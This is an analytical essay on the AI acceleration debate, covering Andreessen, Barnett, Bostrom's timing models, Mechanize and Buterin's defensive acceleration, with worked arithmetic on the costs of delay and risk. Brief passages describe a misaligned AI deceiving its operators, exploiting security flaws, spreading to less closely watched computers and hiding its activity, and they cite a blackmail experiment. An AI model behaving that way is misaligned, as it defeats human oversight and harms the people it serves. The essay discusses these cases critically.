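Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, examined this dispute closely. They used interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, on which both Andreessen and Yudkowsky appeared in 2023, and an expanded version of the study covers 491 episodes. Two language models separately summarise what each guest says about AI and split the reasoning into premises, and a third model compares their work and settles the result. There are five types of premise:

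- factual ("AI companies train their systems on computers connected to the internet")
- forecast ("AI will make many jobs go away")
- causal ("automation widens the gap between rich and poor")
- definitional ("a claim that nobody can test is not science")
- evaluative ("real human contact is better than contact with AI")

Next, the models pair an optimist's conclusion with a pessimist's and check whether one person could believe both. If not, they identify the premises that clash. They also check whether each clash would disappear if the two speakers settled another one. A clash that would remain is a root of the disagreement.

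The models found four disagreements between Andreessen and Yudkowsky, two of which are root disagreements. The first is whether arguments about extinction are testable. Andreessen says they are not, while Yudkowsky describes a particular moment to watch for, when a system can deceive its operators or get past its security. The second is whether the arguments make sense. Andreessen finds it contradictory to imagine an AI clever enough to destroy the world but so limited that a software bug or a badly worded rule could send it off course. Yudkowsky describes how a misaligned system might find security flaws, reach less closely watched computers, improve itself there and hide what it was doing.

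The remaining disagreements, about how likely a catastrophe is and what counts as science, follow from those two. Truong and colleagues conclude that an apparent dispute about the future is partly about "what kind of claim is admissible as evidence". This suggests that more forecasts would do little to settle the dispute between the two men, and that agreeing beforehand on what would count as a warning sign might help more.

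Understanding what people want is different from being motivated by it, which resolves the contradiction Andreessen sees. A tobacco executive can understand that customers would rather not get cancer and still sell cigarettes. Likewise, an AI that ended up with the wrong aim because of a mistake in its training could understand the mistake and still pursue that aim.

The study found much the same pattern on a larger scale. Of the 9,182 pairs of arguments about extinction it compared, 7,526 conflicted. These conflicts mostly came from different beliefs about how AI will behave, especially about whether its designers can foresee what a complex system will do, and had little to do with values. On this evidence, the two sides usually want the same thing, although Andreessen treats caution as a moral failing in his manifesto.

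The method has limits. Two doctoral students checked the premises extracted from 30 summaries. They had doubts about 11 of 109 chains of reasoning in an earlier version, but accepted 196 of 200 without reservation in a later one. They compared the chains with the summaries rather than the full interviews, so they could have missed mistakes in the summaries. The models also added unstated premises where the logic seemed to need them. They supplied six of the ten in Andreessen's case, and several of those six more or less restate his conclusion. Truong and colleagues did not try to judge who was right. Andreessen makes his harshest moral charge in the manifesto, which came months after the conversation they analyzed.

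### Murder and the list of enemies

In the manifesto, Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths that AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He expects AI to find cures and to prevent car crashes, pandemics and deaths from friendly fire.

The serious argument behind the rhetoric is that regulators have a reason to be too cautious. If a medicines regulator delays a good heart drug for a year, people die whom the drug would have saved, but their families never find out, so nobody complains. If the regulator approves a bad drug, newspapers name the victims. The same could happen with AI. The loss from delaying AI depends on what it can cure and how soon, which the researcher Matthew Barnett has tried to calculate.

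The word "any" makes the claim much broader than the argument supports. A rule about chatbots for children would probably not delay a cancer drug. Some delays might also save lives, for example if a year of extra testing prevented a serious epidemic. Andreessen would have to show that delay causes more deaths than haste, but he doesn't compare the two in the manifesto.

Calling the deaths murder weakens the argument, because murder requires an intent to kill, and someone who wants another round of tests is trying to prevent deaths, though they may be mistaken about how. If failing to produce a life-saving technology were murder, an investor who put money into a photo-sharing app instead of a malaria vaccine would be guilty too. And if AI released too early killed people, the accelerationists would be guilty by the same standard.

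Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) judged that Andreessen would have had a powerful argument if he had stopped at the lives AI could save. Instead, he went on to list his enemies, which he describes as bad ideas rather than bad people. They include existential risk, sustainability, social responsibility, tech ethics, "trust and safety" and risk management. He says that together they form a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life.

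These ideas would form a campaign only if they shared a source or purpose. Andreessen says that many derive from Communism, but he gives no evidence, and it is hard to see how this could be true of risk management, which banks and insurers use to protect their profits. An economist who wants companies to insure against accidents has very little in common with an activist who wants the economy to shrink, and by grouping them together Andreessen avoids answering either. He also doesn't keep to his distinction between ideas and people, since he calls credentialed experts "delusional, unelected, and unaccountable" and says that people who hold the wrong ideas suffer from resentment. When Patel published a critical reply to the manifesto, Andreessen blocked Patel on Twitter.

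Nuclear power is his best example of how excessive caution about a new technology can do great harm. Many countries built far fewer reactors than they had planned and burned coal instead, and air pollution from coal has killed many more people than nuclear accidents have. But he overstates the history when he says the precautionary principle was invented to stop nuclear power. Historians usually trace it to West German air pollution policy in the early 1970s. Construction costs also did much to hold nuclear power back.

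Marcus's *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?* lists some of what Andreessen leaves out, including the Chernobyl disaster, the drug thalidomide and the threat of nuclear war. Marcus's most useful example is aviation. Regulators apply the precautionary principle by making manufacturers show that an airliner is safe before it carries passengers, and flying has become very safe. A deregulationist could reply that airliners are hardly faster than they were in the 1960s and that rules are partly to blame. Flying still became cheap and common under strict safety rules.

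### Accelerationism and deregulation in the same essays

Andreessen says he believes in accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". His patron saints include Land, Beff Jezos, bayeslord and the Italian Futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who celebrated speed and war and later helped write the manifesto of Mussolini's fascists. Andreessen adapts Marinetti's sentence about poetry as a "violent assault" on the unknown, replacing poetry with technology.

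He also treats speed as a duty. In the June essay he calls the spread of AI "a moral obligation" that people owe to themselves and their children. In the manifesto he wants intelligence and energy to drive each other "to infinity", and he proposes raising everyone to the energy use of rich countries and then multiplying it by 1,000. An ordinary advocate of cheap energy doesn't need such a target. An American uses about 9 kilowatts on average, counting industry and transport, so a thousand times that for eight billion people would be about 72,000 terawatts. Nearly all of it would end up as heat, equal to about 60 per cent of what the Earth absorbs from the Sun and enough to warm the planet by 30 degrees Celsius or more. People would therefore have to put most of the machines in space.

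Andreessen disagrees with Land about what the growth is for. He borrows Land's picture of technology and capital as one self-improving machine, but Land sees humanity as the machine's temporary host, while Andreessen insists that "it serves us". He wants 50 billion people or more, on this planet and others, and says that humans will always be the masters of technology. He is therefore much further from Land on AI succession than his list of saints suggests. He never explains how people would stay in charge of machines that thought far better than they did, which Land would probably consider impossible.

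The proposals at the end of the June essay are mostly familiar deregulation. Andreessen wants large companies and start-ups to be free to build AI as fast as they can, without government protection from competition. He wants no legal barriers to open-source AI, partly because students and small firms can learn from it. A free-market economist could support all of these proposals without drawing on Land's ideas.

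He treats misuse similarly, though it is the only one of the five risks he accepts, as a long quotation from the essay in Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023) shows. He thinks a ban would fail because AI is only "math and code", which are much easier to obtain than plutonium. He would rely on existing criminal law and use AI to strengthen defences. His argument against a ban holds for a finished model that anyone can download, but building the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which governments can track more easily than code.

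One of Andreessen's proposals is for American companies, scientists and government to work together so that the West, rather than China, dominates AI. This is neither hands-off nor particularly accelerationist. A strict deregulationist would ask what it would cost and which companies would get the money, while an accelerationist who cared only about the growth of intelligence would not mind if it grew fastest in China.

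### An investor's philosophy

Many critics think the philosophy exists to serve the business. Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, has made this charge against e/acc as a whole. Disconnect, a blog critical of the technology industry, presents the June essay as a new story from a firm that had been one of the loudest promoters of cryptocurrency until that market collapsed.

The circumstances support their suspicion. Andreessen's firm owns shares in AI companies, and the policies he recommends would help the kind of start-ups it invests in. He published both essays on the firm's website, and the firm has since spent heavily on elections. He says people should process safety researchers' statements "appropriately" because somebody pays them, and by that standard readers should discount his own.

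Whether readers should discount Andreessen's arguments because of his financial interests depends on the argument. If a licensing law would shelter OpenAI from competitors, that is true no matter who points it out, and his use of Ricardo would be flawed even if he had no money at stake. His interests matter more where readers have to take his word for something. The manifesto has no footnotes, and he chose which inventions to mention, so readers can reasonably ask why it includes the Green Revolution but not thalidomide.

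The objection also proves less about his sincerity than critics suppose, because a person can profit from a belief and hold it honestly, and investing in technology probably attracts optimists in the first place. Not all investors agree with him. Point Nine, which makes its money in much the same way as Andreessen Horowitz, praised him in its reply for inventing the browser, then told him that he was wrong about the risk.

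## Matthew Barnett's argument from the cost of delay

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who co-founded the automation company Mechanize, compares the deaths from delaying AI with the deaths that haste might cause. Andreessen likened delay to murder but never made that comparison. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) bases its case on people alive today, who would get better medicine and higher incomes sooner. Barnett makes no claim about what the universe favours, and he writes that AI replacing humanity would be "an absolute disaster" for the eight billion people now living.

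Barnett is answering longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future matter most because nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born. He thinks nobody can predict such effects. Experts still disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years, and no one would accept a ruinous war because someone calculated that it would bring benefits over the next billion years. He would judge AI policy the way people judge most other policies, by its foreseeable consequences.

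He also argues that the dangers and benefits of AI depend on similar capabilities. Most accounts of how AI could kill everyone assume that it would be extraordinarily capable, for example at building machines out of single molecules, and such an AI could presumably cure diseases too. One reader replied beneath the essay that curing ageing would be harder than destroying humanity, because it is a narrow goal, while destroying humanity could be a side effect of almost any goal that a machine pursued on a large enough scale. The reply weakens the argument, but people who fear very capable AI should still expect large benefits from it if it goes well.

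Barnett has a commercial interest in his conclusion because he co-founded Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces where AI models practise tasks such as fixing software. Its customers are AI companies, and its long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) puts the world's wages at about $60 trillion a year and calls the potential market "absurdly large". All three founders had worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, and Fortune reported that the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called Tamay Besiroglu a "traitor" for the move. Barnett already held similar views in April 2024, a year before the company launched, when he wrote in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* that he was more optimistic about AI than most effective altruists and less likely to support heavy regulation. His financial interest may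 make it harder for him to change his mind, but readers can check his calculations themselves.

### The break-even calculation

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would cost 30 million lives. The delay might also save lives, by giving researchers time to make extinction less likely. With 8.2 billion people alive, it breaks even when

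cut in extinction risk = lives lost to delay / people alive = 30 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.37 percentage points.

A delay that cut the risk by more than this would save more lives than it lost. This threshold is proportional to the share of deaths AI would prevent. The last column of the table also counts people not yet born, assuming births continue at about 130 million a year for the next thousand years.

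| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to a one-year delay | Break-even cut in risk, counting people now alive | Break-even cut in risk, counting 1,000 years of births as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 million | 0.07 points | 0.004 points |
| 25% | 15 million | 0.18 points | 0.01 points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.37 points | 0.02 points |
| 100% | 60 million | 0.73 points | 0.04 points |

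Barnett gives two examples. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Both judgements hold up if only living people count. A ten-point reduction saves 820 million expected lives, far more than the number of people who die in a year. A one-point reduction saves 82 million, while about 600 million people would die in a decade at the present rate. Barnett writes "nearly a billion", which is too high, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it. The ten-year delay would lose more lives than it saved even if AI could prevent only about one in seven of those deaths.

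Most real proposals fall between Barnett's examples, and whether they are worthwhile depends on numbers nobody knows. A one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by half a percentage point would be worthwhile if AI prevented half of all deaths, but not if it prevented all of them. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent can't justify even a one-year delay, because it can't remove more risk than there is. If they put the chance at 10 per cent, the delay would need to remove only about a twenty-seventh of the risk.

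Counting years of life instead of lives makes delay look less harmful, because most people who die are old. Suppose AI would give each person it saved ten more years, while extinction would take an average of 40 years from everyone. The break-even point for half of all deaths then drops from 0.37 to about 0.09 points. If AI could make old people young again, the figure would go back up, because each death would then take away about as many years as extinction would take from each person.

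Another of Barnett's readers, Charlie Guthmann, pointed out that new drugs take at least seven years to be approved, and that even if AI is good enough in 2030, it might have little effect on the drugs people take before the early 2040s. But if cures arrive twelve years after the AI that finds them, postponing the AI by a year still postpones the cures by a year. Delay would do less harm only if something else were holding medicine up in the meantime, such as a shortage of laboratories that would take just as long to build whether or not AI was delayed.

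There is some reason to expect this. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that AI's ability to improve AI could accelerate without its ability to do economically valuable work in general accelerating too. Barnett himself says that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, which needed an industry to supply liquid helium. He concludes that the world needs both clever medical programs and general-purpose AI workers that can build such industries. He may be right, but his forecast then depends on factories, hospitals and regulators over several decades, and he distrusts that kind of forecast when longtermists make it. Guthmann complained that Barnett claims ignorance about the harms while treating the benefits as guaranteed.

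### Would waiting make AI safer?

Barnett thinks the risk of extinction is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found the faults and corrected them, and that a pause would mostly interrupt this process. This argument is a good reason to release weaker AI systems before stronger ones but, like Verdon's case for variety, it does not cover a failure that nobody survives. Learning from use also takes time, and a reader who agreed with Barnett about its value asked why he wanted AI to go faster, since people find it harder to adapt to quick change.

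As evidence, Barnett notes that language models follow instructions and safety rules better than they did a few years ago. He sees "no empirical basis" for thinking that their good behaviour is an act. Good behaviour in ordinary conversations is evidence for his view, but Anthropic's blackmail experiment shows that it may not carry over when a model acts on its own. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, offers too little evidence. They say they want to engage with their critics, and Barnett's essay argues with safety advocates without accusing them of murder or of belonging to a cult.

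Barnett also says he can't find a historical case that clearly vindicated a general principle of caution, and he doubts that Britain would have gained by industrialising more slowly. The Industrial Revolution is a fair example, but thalidomide is a smaller one that supports caution. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an official at the American drug regulator, repeatedly refused to approve the drug until its maker supplied better safety data. Thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of children in other countries, and the delay prevented nearly all such cases in the United States.

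Barnett prefers "a presumption of liberty", because restrictions require coercion. Many deregulationists would agree, but his argument from the cost of delay is separate and can support different policies. If a large public research programme brought the same cures a year earlier, it would save the same 30 million people, even though the government would have to tax people to pay for it.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

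The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for putting safety before speed in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), though the paper begins with what sounds like an argument for haste. The local supercluster of galaxies has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose the chance of more than 10 trillion lives.

He then compares this loss with the loss from never settling them at all. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can speed up or slow down technology only by years or perhaps decades. If the future lasts a billion years, a 1 per cent chance of losing it is as bad as a delay of 10 million years. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore make extinction less likely, almost regardless of how long that takes. By this reasoning, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by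 more than one ten-millionth of a percentage point.

Barnett replies that Bostrom's argument applies better to an asteroid than to AI. An asteroid could leave no one on Earth to settle the stars, but AI systems that killed humanity might go on to settle them, so there could be as many future minds as if humanity had survived. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement" and thinks its harm should be measured by the eight billion people it would kill.

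One weakness of Barnett's reply is that AI could help to kill everyone without surviving itself. Toby Tremlett, another reader, gave the example of someone using AI to make a biological weapon before machines could run power stations without people. The reply also requires a world of AIs to be about as valuable as a world of humans and their descendants. In *The standard case for delaying AI*, Barnett argues that people who prefer the human future are relying on more than utilitarianism, since a strict utilitarian would count the welfare of AIs too. This is a fair point against strict utilitarians who are sure that AIs will have good lives, but nobody knows whether AIs will feel anything, and most people who want humanity to survive never claimed to be strict utilitarians.

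A reader named Denkenberger objected that unless the two futures had almost exactly the same value, the difference between them would be astronomical. Barnett answered that preventing an AI takeover might only postpone it, in which case the benefit would be a short extra period of human control. Denkenberger replied that even a small chance of keeping control for good would be enough. The arithmetic supports this reply, because if human control had only a 1 per cent chance of lasting and an AI world were worth nothing, Bostrom's percentage point of risk reduction would still justify a delay of 100,000 years.

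Barnett's doubt about prediction is harder to answer, because a calculation this large can justify nearly anything and nobody can check it. But people do know something about the future. Guthmann suggested that an observer five million years ago who knew humans were coming could not have foreseen cities, but might well have guessed that chimpanzees would do badly. Safety advocates can also make their case without counting on space settlement. In the table, counting only a thousand years of births makes the break-even point about seventeen times lower.

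### Bostrom's calculation for the living

Bostrom noted in 2003 that the conclusion changes for anyone who cares mainly about existing people. Such a person has a reason to want speed, since people who die of old age before the cures arrive gain nothing from them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) develops this idea in detail and compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation is still in danger, and about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

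His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, everyone could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 more years. If launching superintelligence at once has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

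Life expectancy is an average, so it could rise from 40 years to 56 even with a 96 per cent chance that everyone would die immediately. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them on the spot. His later models account for this reluctance and for the option of waiting while AI becomes safer.

In the basic timing model, waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of safety work reduces the risk by more than the annual death rate multiplied by the chance that a launch would succeed, less a small amount for deaths that would happen even after a success. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, waiting reduces the risk by about 2.1 points a year, while the expected loss from deaths is about 1.9 points, so waiting is only just worthwhile. In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch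 is after eight months.

The estimate that waiting loses 1.9 points a year is much too high. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into an annual death rate of one in 40, or 2.5 per cent. The real rate is about 0.73 per cent, because most people alive are decades from death. With that rate, waiting loses about 0.5 points a year, and the same formula gives an optimal delay of nearly twelve years. Today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, which shortens the optimal delay to about ten years. The paper's later models keep the rate of one in 40, so they too overstate the case for an early launch.

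The results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also vary with other assumptions. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the optimal wait falls to zero. When the initial risk is only 1 per cent, launching at once is best in almost every version.

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would develop the technology quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely, because researchers can learn most about safety from the finished system. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a similar idea among the common reasons for not slowing down earlier. But the pause would have to come when competition was fiercest. Bostrom thinks a leading company could safely pause until it had used up its lead over rivals,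 but he estimates that current leads are a few months. He also warns that a government pause might drive work into military programmes or less careful countries, or become permanent.

The comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but a launch would impose its risks on everyone, including healthy children. Bostrom says that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young and comfortable ones, so no single date suits everybody. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even higher risks. A developer may therefore sincerely consider a risk reasonable when it is too high for the rest of the world.

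In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström treats Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The label only partly fits, since Bostrom recommends a pause and says his models do not support any particular policy. In the discussion of the paper, one critic predicted that people would quote the surgery metaphor and forget the qualifications. Bostrom answered that he would not, all things considered, endorse caring only about existing people, but that this might be one part of a more complicated view, so the paper doesn't retract *Astronomical Waste*.

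### Is the future of AI already written?

Mechanize also argues that the world has little choice. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but it will still reach the bottom. They argue that AI that fully replaces workers is inevitable because it will outcompete AI that only helps them. For example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once.

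Their main evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the modern aluminium smelting method in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues add that the Aztecs, after more than 10,000 years of separation from Europe, had irrigation, currency, tax officials and cities with street grids, much as the Spanish did.

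These cases show that an invention rarely depends on one person, but they are weaker evidence about what societies do with it. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but not on carts. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, while Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, household refrigerators run on electricity rather than gas because of the electric power industry's influence over consumers, not because electricity was bound to win.

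Barnett and colleagues answer some of these examples. They argue that countries can give up nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job, and that countries haven't cloned humans because cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They therefore limit their claim to technologies that offer quick and overwhelming economic or military benefits, such as nuclear weapons. They also cite Britain's failure to stop its industrial machinery from spreading abroad in the early nineteenth century and the American government's failure to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s.

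The narrower claim is much more plausible, and AI probably fits it better than anything else. Nuclear weapons are a mixed example. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and nine have them today. Treaties, inspections and threats did a lot to limit who got the bomb, though they did not prevent it from being built. Biological weapons are also a mixed example. The United States gave them up in 1969 and most countries later banned them, but the Soviet Union signed the ban and secretly built a huge programme.

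Genetic engineering is a counterexample to the idea that people must either race ahead with a valuable technology or give it up. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Most did, and the work restarted within about two years under safety rules. Insulin from engineered bacteria reached patients in 1982. The pause was short and involved few researchers, so it was far easier to arrange than a pause by today's AI companies would be.

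Critics of the essay have focused on human choice. Luke Drago, who co-founded an AI company himself, argues in *Technocalvinism* that societies can favour some technologies over others. Kulveit objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that the argument ignores how groups might become better at acting together. Humanity is not well coordinated now, but if it became so, it could choose its technologies deliberately. This is possible, though it would have to happen quickly to affect AI.

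Taken strictly, Mechanize's claim has the same flaw as Verdon's appeal to inevitability. If nobody's choices affect how technology develops, a company founded to hasten automation is as pointless as a campaign to delay it. Barnett and colleagues avoid this contradiction by saying that the outcome is fixed but its timing is not. They concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology, and they end their essay by inviting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable".

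But if people can change when AI arrives, its inevitability is no longer an argument against safety advocates. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, bringing it forward by one day would save about 82,000 people, which is a serious reason to join Mechanize. Someone who believes that another day of testing would cut the risk of extinction by more than a thousandth of a percentage point has an equally serious reason to delay AI by a day. Mechanize's own contribution also looks smaller in light of the telephone's history. Gray would have had a telephone without Bell, and if Mechanize closed, other companies would presumably sell AI developers something similar.

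Even if full automation is inevitable, how people will fare under it is still open. Two countries may both have machines that can do every job, but only one may have reliable machines and citizens who own a share of what the machines produce. Barnett and colleagues predict that full automation will bring abundance, longer lives and an end to chronic pain, but these benefits don't follow from the claim that machines will do the work.

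## Vitalik Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin agrees with Barnett that delaying useful technology does great harm, but he rejects the idea that technology follows a course nobody chooses. He created Ethereum at 19, and Fortune (2023) describes it as the world's second most valuable blockchain. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so no single owner can alter it. In November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto, Buterin answered it with a 10,000-word essay, *My techno-optimism* (2023). The essay proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power, ahead of those that do the opposite.

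### Direction as well as speed

Buterin shares much of the accelerationists' view of history. He presents a chart of life expectancy, which rose so much over the past century that even the world wars look like brief dips. He thinks America's drug regulator is far too slow to approve treatments, and arguments for slowing technology down make him "very uneasy".

Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about how technology repairs the damage it does. He agrees that new technology often solves the problems of old technology, but only because people set out to make it do so. London's air is far cleaner now than during the Great Smog of 1952, and solar panels became cheap after decades of worry about the climate persuaded governments and companies to fund the research. He concludes that the pursuit of profit alone will not steer technology in the right directions. His examples support this, but in each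 of them people acted after the harm was visible, and he accepts that a hostile superintelligence might leave nobody to act.

Buterin fears permanent dictatorship almost as much as extinction. Rulers have always depended on soldiers who might refuse an order and on officials who could not watch everybody. A dictator with AI surveillance and an army of robots would need neither. Buterin notes that OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, and he worries that similar tools could let an elite of that size control a country.

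Buterin values defensive technology partly because he thinks freedom survives best where attack is difficult. Mountains helped Switzerland keep a government that leaves most decisions to its cantons and referendums. On the open Eurasian steppe, people had to conquer or be conquered. Being hard to attack gives a free society a better chance of lasting but does not create one. Afghanistan's mountains have frustrated many invaders without making the country liberal.

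A technology can protect people and still concentrate power, or spread power and still be dangerous. Here is an example of each combination:

| | Spreads power | Concentrates power |
|---|---|---|
| **Favours defence** | Air filters and vaccines that anyone may copy | Cameras that everyone must wear and a central authority monitors |
| **Favours attack** | Published instructions for making a deadly virus | A robot army that obeys one ruler |

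Buterin wants the technologies in the top left corner developed first. Effective altruists came up with the idea of choosing which inventions to speed up, which they call differential technology development. Buterin describes d/acc both as a rebranding of their idea and as a more selective kind of e/acc. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) praised the essay for combining ideas that people often think are in tension.

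The essay's tone also helped, because Buterin does not call anyone a doomer or a murderer. But he complains that the AI safety movement mostly tells developers "you should just stop", while e/acc tells them they are already heroes. He wanted to give developers something useful and profitable to build.

### A virus, a spammer and a misleading post

In a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin imagines a new virus in 2042. Scientists have identified it, and an update lets pocket air testers recognise it in a single breath. Within weeks, any modern hospital can make a vaccine from open-source instructions. Filters already clean most indoor air. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the outbreak is over in two months.

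An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. For a virus that normally spreads to three people, clean air might halve the number to 1.5. If the 60 per cent who follow the advice infect nobody, the number falls to 0.6. But if following the advice only halves their chance of infecting others, it falls to just 1.05 and the outbreak slowly grows. Buterin considered a much worse virus, which each patient passes to 18 people, in a 2024 interview with Robert Wiblin for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The same measures at their best would leave that number at 3.6, so survival would depend on early detection and quick vaccines.

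Air filters are nearly ideal defensive technology because nobody can infect anyone with them. Equipment for making vaccines quickly is less ideal, since some of it might also help someone make a virus. Buterin has funded defensive technology through Balvi, which grew out of a windfall of a joke cryptocurrency. The fund pays for work on air quality and vaccines on condition that the results are open source.

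Buterin's main tool in cybersecurity is the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Websites that want to keep out spammers often make everyone log in, or block whole countries. Modern passports offer another way, because they have a chip with the holder's details and a digital signature from the government. A phone could read the chip and prove to a website that its owner holds a genuine passport from a certain country, without giving a name or number. It could also produce a code that is always the same for that passport on that website, so a banned spammer could not return under a new name. The website would hold no list of identities for hackers to steal, but it would still have to trust governments not to issue passports to people who don't exist.

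Buterin treats misinformation separately because people disagree about who the attacker is. He admires Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) in which users write corrections to posts and other users rate them. If 80 per cent of raters lean left and 20 per cent lean right, a correction supported by 90 per cent of the left and 10 per cent of the right has the support of 74 per cent of all raters. In a simple vote, it would beat a correction supported by 70 per cent of each group. Community Notes estimates how much of a correction's support comes from raters' political leanings and discounts that part. In a simplified version that gives both sides equal weight, the first correction scores 50 and the second 70, so readers see the second. No official has to decide what is true, but a true correction stays hidden if one side refuses to accept it.

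Someone has to pay for all this, and companies will spend too little on clean air or free software because they can't charge everyone who benefits. Buterin has long promoted quadratic funding, in which a common fund tops up small donations. A project receives

(√first donation + √second donation + …)².

A project gets $10,000 if a hundred people give $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives $100. The formula rewards wide support, but critics told Buterin that it turned into a popularity contest. His newer scheme asks jurors to compare two projects at a time and uses competing AI models to extend their judgements to thousands of other projects. Free-market economists could accept such schemes if donations were voluntary, but repealing rules would not create any of these defences.

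Buterin's list of defensive technologies includes blockchains, and he made his name and fortune with one. This stake is a reason to scrutinize his case for blockchains more closely than his case for air filters.

### Liability and a pause button

AI safety advocates argued that if human-level AI was three years away and superintelligence another three, there would be no time to build the defences Buterin proposed, so governments also had to slow the dangerous work. He considered this the most compelling criticism of his first essay. In his second essay, he asked which rules he would support if AI was very risky and superintelligence might be only five years away.

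Buterin starts with legal liability, which makes people pay for the damage they cause. He would apply it to users first, because they decide what an AI does. Users who feared a lawsuit would want tools that stay under their control, which he calls "mecha suits for the human mind", rather than machines that act on their own. But a user may be anonymous or poor, so he would also hold liable the companies that develop the model or offer it as a service.

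Buterin also suggests making the owners of hijacked equipment liable. If an AI broke into a laboratory's DNA printer and used it to make a virus, the laboratory would owe some of the damages. This would give every laboratory a reason to secure its machines, though it seems harsh on the victim of a break-in.

Many free-market economists like liability because it doesn't require lawmakers to guess how a technology will develop. Buterin criticized a California bill, SB 1047, for relying on such a guess. The bill would have required safety measures for AI models costing more than $100 million to train. He rejected the charge that it threatened open-source AI, but he thought the threshold would soon be obsolete because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained an excellent model for about $6 million.

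Liability works poorly for the largest disasters. A company worth $10 billion can lose no more than that, so it has the same financial reason to prevent $10 billion of harm as to prevent $1 trillion. If humanity went extinct, no court would be left to award damages. Buterin also expects any safety law to exempt the military, which he thinks is the most likely source of a catastrophe involving superintelligence.

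If he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would support a means of cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. He thinks a year of urgent, wartime-style work on safety could be worth a hundred years of complacency. He attaches several conditions:

- The system would cover industrial AI hardware, not laptops and other consumer devices.
- Governments would build it in advance but use it only at a critical moment, for example if a nearly superintelligent AI began to do things that risked a catastrophe.
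- Each new industrial chip would stop working unless it received signatures from three major international bodies every week, at least one of them without military ties.
- The same signatures would unlock every chip, so nobody could keep one country's machines running while the rest stood idle.

Most AI safety laws ask developers to test their models, publish their plans or report accidents. Although Buterin calls his philosophy defensive acceleration, he would go much further and let international bodies switch off nearly all the world's AI data centres. In his first essay, he had already wondered whether the public might prefer an outright ban on research into extremely advanced AI over a licensing system that left that research to a few companies.

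Buterin ran nine polls on social media that asked whether people would rather see one group monopolise advanced AI for a decade or delay it by ten years for everyone. The proposed monopolists included a company, a government and an international body. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. The polls were small, and people who follow the founder of Ethereum are probably unusually wary of central power, so the results are weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

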